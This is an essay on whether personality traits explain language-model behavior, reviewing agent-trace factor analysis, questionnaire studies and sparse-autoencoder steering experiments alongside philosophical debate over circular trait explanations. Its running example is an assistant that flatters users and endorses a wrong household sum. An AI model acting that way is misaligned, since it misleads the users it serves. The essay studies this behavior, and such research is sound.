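Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind on language models in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They studied agents, which are models connected to software, called a harness, that lets them act, for instance by running commands or searching the web. Each run leaves a complete record of what the model wrote and did, so the researchers could study behavior that nobody had staged for a personality test.

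The researchers collected 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. They discarded runs that were too short or poorly documented, and models that had attempted only one type of task. They then took at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness, so that the largest benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models across 12 types of task, including software engineering, office work and dialogue.

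Zhao and colleagues described each run with 318 numerical features. They derived 211 of them by having another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label each of the agent's steps using ten categories, such as planning, reasoning and executing. From these labels they calculated, for example, how often a planning step followed a reasoning step. The other 107 came from LIWC-22, a program that counts different kinds of words, such as pronouns, polite words and words for positive emotion.

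A model might seem to plan a lot only because researchers mostly gave it tasks that need planning. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues treated each feature's value *y* in a run as a sum:

*y* = *μ* + *α* + *β* + *γ* + *e*

Here *μ* is a constant, *α* is the effect of the task type, *β* is the effect of the harness, *γ* is the effect of the model, and *e* is the remainder. They estimated the task and harness effects and subtracted them. Every feature then had to pass three filters.

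The first filter checks that a model behaves in much the same way when it does the same type of task again. Zhao and colleagues randomly split each model's runs on a task type into two halves, averaged the feature in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. Since each half has only half the runs, its averages are noisier than the full ones, and the correlation comes out too low. The Spearman-Brown formula with *k* = 2 corrects for this:

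corrected value = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

If the halves correlate at 0.54, for example, the corrected value is 1.08 / 1.54, or 0.70. The cutoff was 0.70, a common convention in psychological testing, and 179 of the 318 features met it.

The second filter tests whether a feature generalizes across task types. For each pair of task types, Zhao and colleagues correlated the models' average scores on one with their average scores on the other, then took the mean correlation over all pairs. A feature passed if this mean was at least 0.3, which meant that models that scored high on it in one task type, such as dialogue, also tended to score high in others, such as software engineering. This left 118 features.

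For the last filter, they calculated how much of the remaining variation in a feature lay between models, as opposed to between different runs of the same model:

ICC = *σ*²(between models) / [*σ*²(between models) + *σ*²(within models)]

ICC is short for intraclass correlation, and *σ*² stands for variance, a measure of spread. Features needed an ICC of at least 0.10 to be kept. This left 31 features about actions and 48 about language, for a total of 79.

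Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five, to see which of the surviving features vary together across models. They found two factors among the action features and four among the language features.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
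| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.7 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 |
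| Absolutist | Uses many words like "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models score near the average |

To check that no single task type was responsible for these results, they repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different type each time. The two action factors were almost unchanged in every repetition. The language factors were less stable. The analysis found four of them in only six repetitions, and the absolutist factor was the weakest.

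### How much the six factors cover

These results refute the first premise for at least some tendencies of models. Models that plan more than others when writing software also tend to plan more elsewhere, so "this model plans a lot" describes more than its behavior on one task. But according to the generality reply, a single trait should also connect behaviors that look unlike each other, and the factors give weaker support for this.

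Of the 31 action features, ten measure how often a model plans, whether over the whole run, in one part of it or right after another kind of step. Nine more do the same for reasoning. A model that plans at nearly every step will score high on all ten planning features whatever else it does, so they are bound to form a factor. Planful models also vary their activities more and spend less time retrieving information, but much of the planful factor is planning counted in ten ways. The language features overlap too, because a word like "we" counts as a pronoun, a personal pronoun and a function word.

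Zhao and colleagues named the factors after finding them. This is normal practice and guards against forcing human categories onto models, but a name can imply more than the features behind it. A model scores high on the responsible factor by writing "we", "please" and "thanks", and the factor doesn't measure whether the model admits mistakes or finishes what it starts. Saying that a model thanks users because it is responsible would therefore be circular, like the answer Molière's candidate gives.

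Four of the six factors measure wording, where consistency is easiest to find. In people, according to W. W. Norton, expressive behavior such as gesturing or talking loudly tends to be consistent across situations, while behavior that serves a goal, such as trying to impress someone, depends more on the situation. A model's frequent use of "let me check" may be more like an accent than a character trait. None of the 79 features measures whether a model endorses a user's wrong sum, which is a matter of what the model says rather than how it phrases it.

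The bar of 0.3 for consistency across tasks is also modest. Zhao and colleagues chose it because correlations in research on human personality rarely exceed it, so the models had to be about as consistent as people. But Mischel used this same figure to argue that people are not very consistent. Zhao and colleagues also correlated averages over many runs, which reach 0.3 more easily than single acts do, for the reason Epstein gave. They accepted pairs of task types with as few as four models in common, and a correlation based on four models can easily be large by chance. Still, nearly half of the 79 features reached 0.5 or more, well above the minimum.

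An ICC of 0.10 is also a lenient threshold, since 90 percent of the remaining variation can still be between runs of the same model. For the share of an agent's activity that was planning, the ICC was 0.24, so about three quarters of the variation was within models. An observer who knew which model was running would not be much better at predicting how much it planned in a particular run. The ICC also can't detect a trait that all models share equally. If every assistant flattered its users to the same degree, flattery would fail this filter.

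The labels behind the planful and deliberate factors may also be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with a human's on 56 steps from eight runs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. Random labeling errors would mostly hide differences between the agents. But if GPT-OSS-120B tended to mistake a certain phrase for planning, an agent that often used that phrase would look planful on every task.

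### Questionnaires

Most research on the personality of language models has used questionnaires instead of records of behavior. If a model's agreeableness were as general as defenders hope, it should show in the model's answers about itself as well as in its work. Zhao and colleagues compared their factor scores with the models' self-reports on a Big Five questionnaire and found almost no relation. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, and no correlation was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

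The pairs expected to match did not correlate more strongly. The energetic factor correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.07, and the planful factor with conscientiousness at 0.12. The responsible factor correlated with agreeableness at −0.20, so models that more often wrote "please" and "we" described themselves as slightly less agreeable, though a correlation of this size could be due to chance. In people, the corresponding correlations are around 0.30.

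This could mean that the models' self-reports are poor evidence of how they behave, a possibility other researchers have tested more directly by selecting behaviors for that purpose. The trait names may also be misleading. Human extraversion includes seeking out company, and we have no strong reason to expect a model that writes "Great, I can see the file" to claim that it enjoys parties. The weak correlations are evidence against a single trait that covers both the questionnaire answers and the behavior during work, but they don't show which of the two, if either, measures extraversion.

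Models' answers to personality questionnaires often change when a question is reworded, which is about the mildest change of situation a tester can make. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* gave people and models several versions of standard questionnaires. The models answered inconsistently across versions, and their scores also varied more than people's when they retook a test. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Akshat Gupta and colleagues in which even the order of the answer options affected the results. A score that depends on that order fails the test of generality before anyone compares it with behavior. Newer models may answer more consistently, but a tester would have to show this before relying on their scores.

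Steady answers would not be enough to show that a model has the trait either. Psychologists add up answers to several questions to get a person's agreeableness score because people who say they are considerate also tend to say they are trusting and cooperative. They call this grouping of answers the factor structure. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tom Sühr and colleagues found in 2025 that models' answers do not reproduce the human structure. If a model's answers about being considerate and being trusting don't go together, their sum doesn't measure a single tendency, even if it is labeled "agreeableness". This removes the main reason for applying the human scale to models, though models' answers might still group together in some other way.

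### From a shared factor to a shared cause

Suppose a better study supported the defender by finding that, across many models, endorsing wrong sums, praising weak poems and apologizing needlessly all rise and fall together, and form a factor that deserves the name "agreeable". It would be reasonable to guess that something in each model produces all three behaviors, but factor analysis does not establish this. Psychologists often make the same kind of inference about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how researchers who find that certain trait words go together treat this as a reason to posit an underlying trait.

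In the simplest case, with one factor, the method gives each behavior a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The loadings have to reproduce the correlations between the behaviors, so that for behaviors *i* and *j*

*r*ᵢⱼ ≈ *λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ

If endorsing sums has a loading of 0.9 and praising poems has a loading of 0.8, the two should correlate at about 0.72, the product of the loadings. When this holds for many pairs of behaviors, a single number per model summarizes the pattern well. But different arrangements of causes can produce the same correlations.

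Charles Spearman inferred a single general ability from correlations between scores on different mental tests. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against him that many independent influences could produce the same correlations. Suppose 100 small, independent influences affect how a model writes, and each of ten behaviors depends on a random half of them. Any two behaviors will share about 25 of the 50 influences that affect each one, so if every influence counts equally, the two will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. One factor fits this pattern very well, with a loading of about 0.71 for every behavior (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5), yet it is unlikely that even one of the 100 influences affects all ten behaviors. Such an arrangement is plausible in a network with billions of weights.

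A factor can also come from a common history. Houses built under a new building code may have thicker insulation, more smoke alarms and wider doors than older houses. Across a city these features would form a factor, which an analyst might call "modern". The features occur together because of the code. Nothing inside a particular house produces both the insulation and the wide doors, and taking out the smoke alarms would not make the house colder.

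Something similar may be true of the factors that Zhao and colleagues found. Their 80 models came from only eleven developers, and models from the same developer are likely to have had similar training. Almost all of OpenAI's models, for example, scored below average on the planful factor. Newer models were also more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date), less energetic (−0.53) and less responsible (−0.68). Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers now train models for agent work in ways that reward terse execution over the conversational style of earlier models. If so, "please" and "we" may have declined together because the same change in training discouraged both, whether or not a single mechanism in the model produces them.

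Zhao and colleagues gave each model one average per feature and looked for patterns across models, so their factors describe how models differ from each other, but not how any one model's behavior varies across situations. Two models can have the same score for different reasons, like Mischel's two aggressive people. One assistant might endorse wrong sums mainly when the user claims to be an accountant, and another mainly when the user seems upset. Both could have the same average and fairly be called "agreeable", but the first would be deferring to authority and the second avoiding distress.

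If flattery and endorsing wrong sums have a common source in the assistant, an engineer who removes that source should reduce both. If they have separate sources that similar training happened to strengthen together, the engineer could eliminate the flattery and still have an assistant that endorses wrong sums. Correlations across models can't distinguish these possibilities, however many situations they cover. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside a model, or change one behavior and see whether the other changes too.

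## Looking for the trait inside the model

The objection's second premise is that nobody can identify a model's agreeableness apart from the agreeing answers it is supposed to explain. To refute this, a defender of trait explanations has to find something in the model that helps produce those answers and describe it without mentioning them. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether human traits can be identified this way, mostly without being able to observe what inside a person produces the behavior.

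### McCrae and Costa against Boag

McCrae and Costa put traits at the start of a causal chain. In their model, a trait such as agreeableness is a basic disposition. Over the years it combines with outside influences, especially a shared culture, to produce habits, attitudes and skills, which they call characteristic adaptations. These adaptations and the immediate situation together produce a particular act. If a woman lends her neighbor a ladder, the direct explanation is that he asked and she is in the habit of helping. Her agreeableness explains the loan only indirectly, because it contributed to the habit.

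This separates the trait from the behavior, since someone could acquire the same habit in another way, such as from a strict upbringing. But it leaves the trait with little content. As Boag points out, McCrae and Costa deny that traits are motives, wishes or attitudes, or patterns of these. Since they don't identify traits with anything biological either, they describe a trait only as a tendency to produce certain patterns.

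Boag objects that a tendency is the wrong kind of thing to be a cause. He distinguishes a thing's own properties from its relations to other things. Anna may be different from Ben, for example, but examining Anna alone wouldn't reveal the difference. Boag thinks tendencies are similar, because "John tends to gossip" relates John to gossiping without specifying what about John leads him to gossip. He accepts that something about John must do so, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie called the ground of the disposition, but he holds that this ground does all the causing, as the molecular structure of glass does when glass breaks.

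On David Lewis's analysis, anyone who ascribes a disposition is already saying that such a ground exists. The remaining disagreement is about whether someone can explain an event by referring to a cause they can't describe, and Boag thinks they can't. McCrae and Costa also argue that traits are justified because they allow new predictions, but Boag replies that a successful prediction doesn't identify a cause.

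Later writers have taken both sides. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* repeats the circularity charge against the Big Five. *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* rejects Boag's demand altogether, on the grounds that explanations in terms of a person's reasons don't have to reduce to anything material.

### Eysenck's biological proposal

The psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed a physical basis for extraversion. He wrote that it is "the product of low cortical arousability" (quoted in Boag) and traced this to a sluggish ascending reticular activating system, a brainstem network that helps keep the brain awake and alert. According to *EEG Beta Power but Not Background Music Predicts the Recall Scores*, the theory is that extraverts have a lower resting level of arousal in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, than introverts. They therefore need more outside stimulation to reach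 their best level of arousal, which would explain a taste for parties and loud music.

This explanation isn't circular, because researchers can measure arousal while a person sits alone in a quiet room. *Eysenck's Theory of Personality and the Role of Background Music* describes the traditional measure, which is the strength of brain waves at 8 to 13 cycles per second, recorded through the scalp. Strong waves in this range indicate low arousal, so finding unusually weak ones in extraverts at rest would count against the theory. The evidence is mixed, and *EEG Beta Power but Not Background Music Predicts the Recall Scores* calls the link between extraversion and arousal speculative. The theory is still better than the answer about opium, because evidence could show it to be false.

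Boag considers this the right kind of explanation, but he concludes that the biology explains the behavior and the trait doesn't. In Eysenck's theory, low arousability causes sociability and other extraverted behavior, and "extraversion" is still a name for that behavior. A defender of traits can reply that "extraversion" might name the low arousability itself, just as "allergy" names an immune reaction and not the rash. Boag allows that if having a trait means having certain properties of the nervous system, those properties could explain the behavior, though one may then wonder what calling them a trait adds.

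### Reading and changing activations

Boag's demand is easier to meet for a model that anyone can download than for a person, because researchers can read and change the model's activations. They can run the same text through the network twice, changing only a few activations the second time. This lets them test whether a pattern of activations helps cause an answer or merely accompanies it.

Knowing which pattern to look at is difficult. For each token, each layer of the network receives a list of numbers, called the residual stream, adds its own output to those numbers, and passes the list on. In one of the models discussed below, the list has 2,048 entries. Researchers often look for a direction in these lists, meaning a particular combination of increases and decreases across the entries, that corresponds to something they can name.

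One method is to train a probe, a simple formula that predicts a label from the activations. Researchers run the model on texts labeled as high or low in a trait, record the activations *h*, and choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*ŷ* = *w* · *h* + *b*

comes out close to 1 for the high texts and close to 0 for the low ones. They measure the probe's success by *R*², which is 1 if it predicts every label perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the trait, but the model may not use that information. A barometer predicts storms, but nobody can start a storm by moving the needle.

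To find out whether a direction affects the model's behavior, researchers use steering. They add a vector *v*, a list of numbers of the same length, to the activations while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes the activations the opposite way. The simplest way to get such a vector, called a mean-difference vector, is to average the activations over the high texts and subtract the average over the low ones.

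A mean-difference vector depends on the labels from the start. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* gives the strength of that direction in the current text. Researchers call each dictionary item a feature. A typical dictionary might have 16,384 features, with at most 64 active for any one token. Training optimizes the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations accurately from a few features, without specifying which concepts those features should represent. The features therefore exist before researchers look for agreeableness or work out what each one might represent.

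### Zhang and colleagues' agreeableness feature

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used an existing sparse autoencoder to search a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for features related to each of the Big Five. They needed texts that differed in little besides the trait, so they had a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, write 500 pairs of sentences for each trait. The sentences in a pair began with the same situation and ended with opposite reactions. In one pair, someone needs reassurance after a breakup, and the agreeable narrator offers "warm, empathetic support" while the disagreeable one concentrates on practical realities.

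For every feature, they counted how many of the 500 high-trait texts and how many of the 500 low-trait texts activated it at least once. They kept features whose two counts differed by at least 80 and that were active in at least a fifth of the texts of one kind. The feature they eventually chose for agreeableness, number 525 at layer 9, was active in 202 of the high texts and 45 of the low ones, so it is selective but missed most of the agreeable texts. It was often most active on words such as "gently", "offer" and "empathy". When Qwen rewrote all the sentences in different words, the counts were 224 and 64, so the feature doesn't depend on a few particular phrases.

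A feature that distinguishes the texts very well may still have little effect on the model's answers, so Zhang and colleagues tested each candidate by steering. They asked the model six open questions per trait, such as how it would behave if someone needed help, at seven strengths from −1 to 1, where 1 meant adding the feature at the highest activation recorded for it during the autoencoder's training. Qwen and then human psychologists judged the answers. A feature passed if, on at least one question, the answers stayed coherent and clearly moved between the high and low ends of the trait. One candidate for conscientiousness was active in 88 percent of the high texts and 10 percent of the low ones, a much bigger gap than for the agreeableness feature, but steering with it left the model's answers almost unchanged.

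The main experiment used TRAIT, a benchmark of requests for advice about everyday situations, such as whether to text an acquaintance to clear things up and apologize. The model explains its reasoning and picks one of several options. Its trait score is the share of its valid answers that are high-trait options.

| Trait | Feature subtracted | No steering | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.628 | 0.705 | 0.785 |
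| Conscientiousness | 0.829 | 0.870 | 0.904 |
| Extraversion | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.661 |
| Neuroticism | 0.102 | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| Openness | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.544 |

The agreeableness score moved by about eight percentage points in each direction, a moderate effect, and at least 94 percent of the answers remained valid. Instructing the model to adopt an agreeable or disagreeable personality moved the score by similar amounts, to 0.758 and 0.610.

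The openness result is much weaker. The score rose by about two points and fell by half a point. Even with a thousand questions, a score near 0.52 would have a standard error of about 0.016 (the square root of 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000), so changes this small could be due to chance. The model may still have something corresponding to openness, since a mean-difference vector at the same layer moved the score to 0.614 in one direction and 0.352 in the other. The feature probably captures only a small part of what affects openness at that layer.

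Zhang and colleagues then tested the same features on SocialEval, a benchmark of interpersonal abilities. Subtracting the agreeableness feature reduced accuracy on anger management from 0.52 to 0.29. Adding it did not improve anger management, and it reduced accuracy on creative skill from 0.63 to 0.47 and on detail management from 0.50 to 0.37. The researchers compare these results with findings that agreeable people do well where cooperation matters and less well at some more self-directed tasks.

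If this comparison held up, it would be good evidence, because nobody selected the feature for its effect on detail management. But some of the differences probably come from very few questions. All the scores for organizational skill are multiples of one eleventh, so a fall from 0.545 to 0.455 may reflect a change in a single answer. The results also match human personality only loosely. Adding the neuroticism feature raised the score for social warmth from 0.50 to 0.56, while adding the agreeableness feature raised it by less than 0.01.

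### Whether the circle returns

A critic can point out that the experiment used trait words at every stage. Qwen wrote texts to be agreeable or disagreeable, the researchers kept features that distinguished the two, and the judges approved features that made the answers more or less agreeable. Saying that the model gives agreeable answers because of a numbered agreeableness feature may therefore sound as circular as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep.

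The critic confuses independence in how a thing is found with independence in what it is. Nobody would have singled out feature 525 without texts labeled by trait. But the feature is a particular direction at a particular layer, and anyone can calculate how active it is on a recipe or a tax form without knowing what agreeableness means. Similarly, geneticists have often found a gene by comparing people who have an inherited disease with people who don't, and they can then describe its sequence without mentioning the disease. Boag requires independence in what the cause is, so feature 525 meets his requirement, although McCrae and Costa's traits did not.

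How researchers find a feature still affects how good their evidence is. If they keep only the features that steer toward agreeableness, they learn nothing new by finding that those features do so, and with enough candidates some will pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using different questions for the main test than for the selection. They also had good reason not to rely on the language model's judgments alone. Of the same 723 candidates, Qwen accepted 286 and a panel of psychologists accepted 138, but only 103 were accepted by both.

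Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) came closer to circular evidence in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They studied 14 open models and made each steering vector from 500 statements that expressed a trait and 500 that expressed its opposite. As they increased the steering strength, the models' trait scores usually rose or fell in nearly a straight line, which accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in 89 percent of cases. But the classifiers that scored the answers were trained on the same statements used to make the vectors. A steered model could therefore score high by writing like those statements, even if its choices had not changed. Blas and colleagues acknowledge this bias and used GPT-5.1 as a separate judge to compare steering methods. By its scores, their vectors worked better than personality instructions in 11 of the 14 models, which is stronger evidence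 that behavior changed.

The critic also argues, more philosophically, that looking inside a model can't settle what agreeableness is, because the labels of internal features depend on behavioral tests. If feature 525 turned out to make the model more quarrelsome in most conversations, researchers would stop calling it the agreeableness feature rather than conclude that quarrelsome models are agreeable.

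This is correct, but it doesn't make the explanation circular, because adding the direction would have the same effect under any name. It does mean researchers who define a trait badly will find the wrong thing inside the model. The words that most activate feature 525 suggest gentleness and comfort, and an assistant can be very gentle while correctly telling a user that 48 and 37 make 85. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the feature makes the model endorse wrong sums, so it is too early to explain the household accounts with it.

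A model may also represent a trait without having it, as a novelist can understand cruelty without being cruel. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They then recorded the model's activations on prompts containing the characters' descriptions of themselves, and found directions in those activations that predicted each character's scores. The directions also separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait, so the model evidently represents the personality described in its prompt.

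These directions had much less influence on what the model did. When Frising and Balcells asked it to pick the five statements out of ten that best described it, steering could move its choices from introverted to extraverted ones. But once the prompt included a description of an extraverted character, steering made no difference at any strength they tried. It also had little visible effect on open-ended answers, though they had no precise way to measure that effect.

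### Two equally good probes

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, compared prediction with causation more directly. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, working as an agent, and the traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and risk calibration, which here means willingness to take risks. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring it out or suppress it, and trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its weight in the probe, turned the probe into a steering vector:

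*v* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

The agent then attempted 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78 percent of its tool calls were requests for help. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, it averaged 0.12 requests for help per task, down from 1.04, and 2.10 other tool calls, up from 0.30.

The probes for risk calibration and tool use came from the same autoencoder at the same layer and were about equally accurate, with *R*² values of 0.795 and 0.792. But they pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.017 (it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles). The tool-use vector increased the agent's tool calls, not counting requests for help, to 1.48 per task at strength 2 and 4.00 at strength 3. Yap reports no such increase for the risk vector at any strength,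 and concludes that its direction accompanies bold or cautious behavior without causing it.

Yap calls the risk direction "causally inert", which is too strong. Steering with this vector made the agent ask for help less often, and in the condition Yap singles out, the agent made no tool calls on 70 percent of tasks, compared with 38 percent without steering. Yap's comparison of all five vectors also shows small increases in tool calls and risk-taking at strength 2, which is hard to reconcile with the report of no increase. It is safer to conclude that two equally accurate probes produced vectors with very different effects, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how steering with its vector will change behavior.

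Blas and colleagues found a similar gap. They trained some probes on activations from a model answering "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described it. In preliminary tests, these probes classified every new example correctly. But when the researchers steered the model on open-ended questions, vectors made from these activations almost never had the strongest effect. Mean-difference vectors made from the full statements did in about 90 percent of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the yes-or-no activations were easy to classify because they carried the meaning of "Yes" and "No", which has little to do with personality.

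Yap also found that adding the autonomy vector only while the model read the prompt made the agent act more independently, but adding it only while the model wrote its response had no detectable effect. The choice between asking and acting is apparently fixed before the model writes anything. Nobody could have worked this out from the meaning of "autonomous", so it is the kind of information about a cause that Boag found missing from accounts of human traits.

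### Five traits or one tendency

A direction might change agreeable behavior without being specific to agreeableness. When Yap measured the effect of every vector on every trait, none had its largest effect on its own trait. The autonomy vector, for example, had an effect of 0.94 on autonomy and 1.00 on tool use, measured in Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results). The persistence vector made the agent less persistent. Yap measured deference by whether the agent asked the user for help, and the deference vector made it less likely to ask. This may be because the prompts for this trait were about following instructions literally and not challenging them, and an agent that does as it is told may have little to ask.

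Yap concludes that the five vectors mostly move a single tendency to act or to defer to the user. The measures exaggerate this pattern. An agent counted as autonomous on a task if it never asked for help and as deferential if it did, so one score had to fall whenever the other rose. An agent that did nothing also counted as autonomous. This is probably why the persistence and risk vectors, which mainly suppressed activity, had the largest effects on autonomy (1.29 each).

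The evidence is better for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, which did make the agent take other actions instead of asking for help. But the actions differed between vectors. About half of the agent's tool calls ran code under the autonomy vector, while 88 percent were web searches under the tool-use vector. The tendency to act may be common to all three, but each vector also affects which actions the agent takes.

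The vectors themselves were almost unrelated, with no cosine similarity above 0.09. Most of them came from different layers, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. But if several unrelated changes inside a model can all make it stop asking for help, that supports McCrae and Costa's view that different mechanisms can underlie the same trait, and it counts against identifying a trait with a single direction.

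The agreeableness feature is clearly not the only thing at layer 9 that affects agreeable answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried a mean-difference vector there, which moved the agreeableness score to 0.807 or 0.422, a much wider range than the feature's 0.785 to 0.628. The strengths of the two interventions are not directly comparable, and the vector may include the feature's direction among others. Even so, it is safer to say that the feature contributes to agreeable answers than that it is the model's agreeableness.

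Blas and colleagues also found that steering one trait moved the others. The average absolute correlation between the target trait's score and the other traits' scores was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Some spillover is to be expected, because traits are correlated in people too. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. But no model reproduced this whole pattern, and fewer than half of the relationships the researchers could check matched it. Human trait categories may therefore not match the way a model's tendencies group together.

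### Checking a direction against the household accounts

Suppose a researcher claims to have found a direction that explains why the assistant agreed that 48 and 37 make 75. The researcher should first test whether the direction has a causal effect. In conversations that weren't used to find it, adding the direction should make the model endorse more wrong sums, and subtracting it should make the model correct more of them. The researcher should also try random vectors of the same size, because any large enough disturbance might make a model worse at arithmetic.

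The steered model must also still be able to answer questions properly. When Zhang and colleagues steered with a mean-difference vector for neuroticism, the trait score rose from 0.212 to 0.929, but only 14 percent of the answers were valid. In one invalid answer, the model repeated more than twenty times that it felt stuck in the situation. In the accounts example, the steered model should still answer 85 when someone asks for the total. If it can't, the direction may have damaged its arithmetic without making it more agreeable.

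Testing whether a direction is specific to one trait requires measuring behavior that it isn't supposed to change. If a direction that makes the model endorse wrong sums also makes it write shorter answers, skip calculations and ask fewer questions, it looks more like a tendency to finish quickly than like agreeableness. Zhang and colleagues give each feature's TRAIT results only for its own trait, so we can't tell from their scores whether feature 525 also makes the model more extraverted.

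Even a direction that passes all these tests may not have contributed to the original answer. Steering shows what happens when researchers make a direction unusually active, but not whether it was active without steering. A doctor can raise a patient's arm by stimulating a nerve, but this doesn't explain why a student raised her hand in class. At full steering strength, Zhang and colleagues added their feature at its highest recorded activation. Subtracting that much where the feature is inactive may push the network into a state that ordinary text never produces.

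To test whether the direction affects behavior without steering, the researcher would record its activity in ordinary conversations and check whether it is higher when the assistant endorses a wrong sum than when it corrects one. The researcher would then rerun the household conversation, removing only as much of the direction as was present. If the direction was inactive throughout that conversation, it doesn't explain the answer, however well it steers the model. If it was active, and the assistant answers 85 once it is removed, the researcher has found part of the cause and can say where in the network it is and how strong it was.

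## Testing trait scores against new behavior

A trait might be worth citing even if nobody has found it inside a model, because it predicts behavior nobody has observed yet. Defenders who argue this way reject the objection's third premise, that calling a model agreeable yields no correct predictions beyond the answers that prompted the label. Suppose a user sees the assistant endorse a few wrong sums, concludes that it is agreeable, and predicts that it will also abandon a correct answer when someone sounds doubtful. If it does, calling it agreeable did more than describe its endorsement of wrong sums.

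### Surplus meaning

This reply draws on a distinction that the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl made in 1948. An intervening variable is only a calculation from things researchers can observe. For example, the expected value of a gamble is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize. A hypothetical construct refers to something unobserved, such as how attractive the gamble seems to the gambler. It has surplus meaning, or meaning beyond the observations that led researchers to introduce it.

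The percentage of wrong sums an assistant endorses is an intervening variable. Agreeableness is a hypothetical construct if the term refers to something that would also affect how the assistant responds to poems and apologies. This broader claim is easier to refute, because the assistant may turn out to criticize poems harshly.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe how psychologists used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire for psychiatric assessment. The test first gained acceptance because its scores distinguished groups of patients from other people. Researchers then tried to describe the personality that went with each pattern of scores. A clinician could use such a description to predict behavior that nobody had yet compared with the test.

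McCrae and Costa use the same idea to answer the charge of circularity. They concede that explaining a pattern of aggressive behavior by a trait of aggressiveness might be circular if nothing more could be said. They think the explanation becomes useful when it "allows inferences which go beyond the observed data" (quoted in Boag). Someone who understands the trait should be able to predict what else goes with it, recognize the unusual forms it takes in particular people, and forecast behavior far into the future.

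### Barometers, flagpoles and thick files

Boag agrees that such predictions are useful but denies that they make a trait an explanation. A psychologist who knows that someone does A, B and C may be able to predict D without knowing why the person does any of them. Boag still wants a description of the trait itself.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, a drop in air pressure makes the mercury in a barometer fall and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. To show that the falling mercury isn't a cause of the rain, Papineau (1978) asks what would have happened without it. The drop in pressure would still have brought rain if the barometer hadn't fallen, but not if water vapor hadn't condensed, so the condensation is a cause of the rain and the barometer's fall isn't.

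A trait score could predict behavior without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. For example, training might affect both how a model describes itself on a questionnaire and how it treats wrong sums. Its questionnaire answers would then predict how often it endorses wrong sums, but changing only those answers would not change how many it endorses.

Some philosophers have linked prediction and explanation much more closely. Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives a well-known counterexample. One can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. One can also calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length and the same angle, but the shadow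 doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

The best predictor of an outcome can explain very little about it. *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion* (Asendorpf, 2016) describes a 1959 study of which psychiatric patients would return to the hospital, in which the thickness of a patient's file was a better predictor than the diagnosis or the staff's judgment. A thick file reflects long and complicated problems, but no one can tell from its thickness what the problems are or how to prevent a relapse. Asendorpf thinks broad traits work in the same way. Conscientiousness predicts how long people live, probably because it combines many separate influences on health, and combining them makes each one harder to find.

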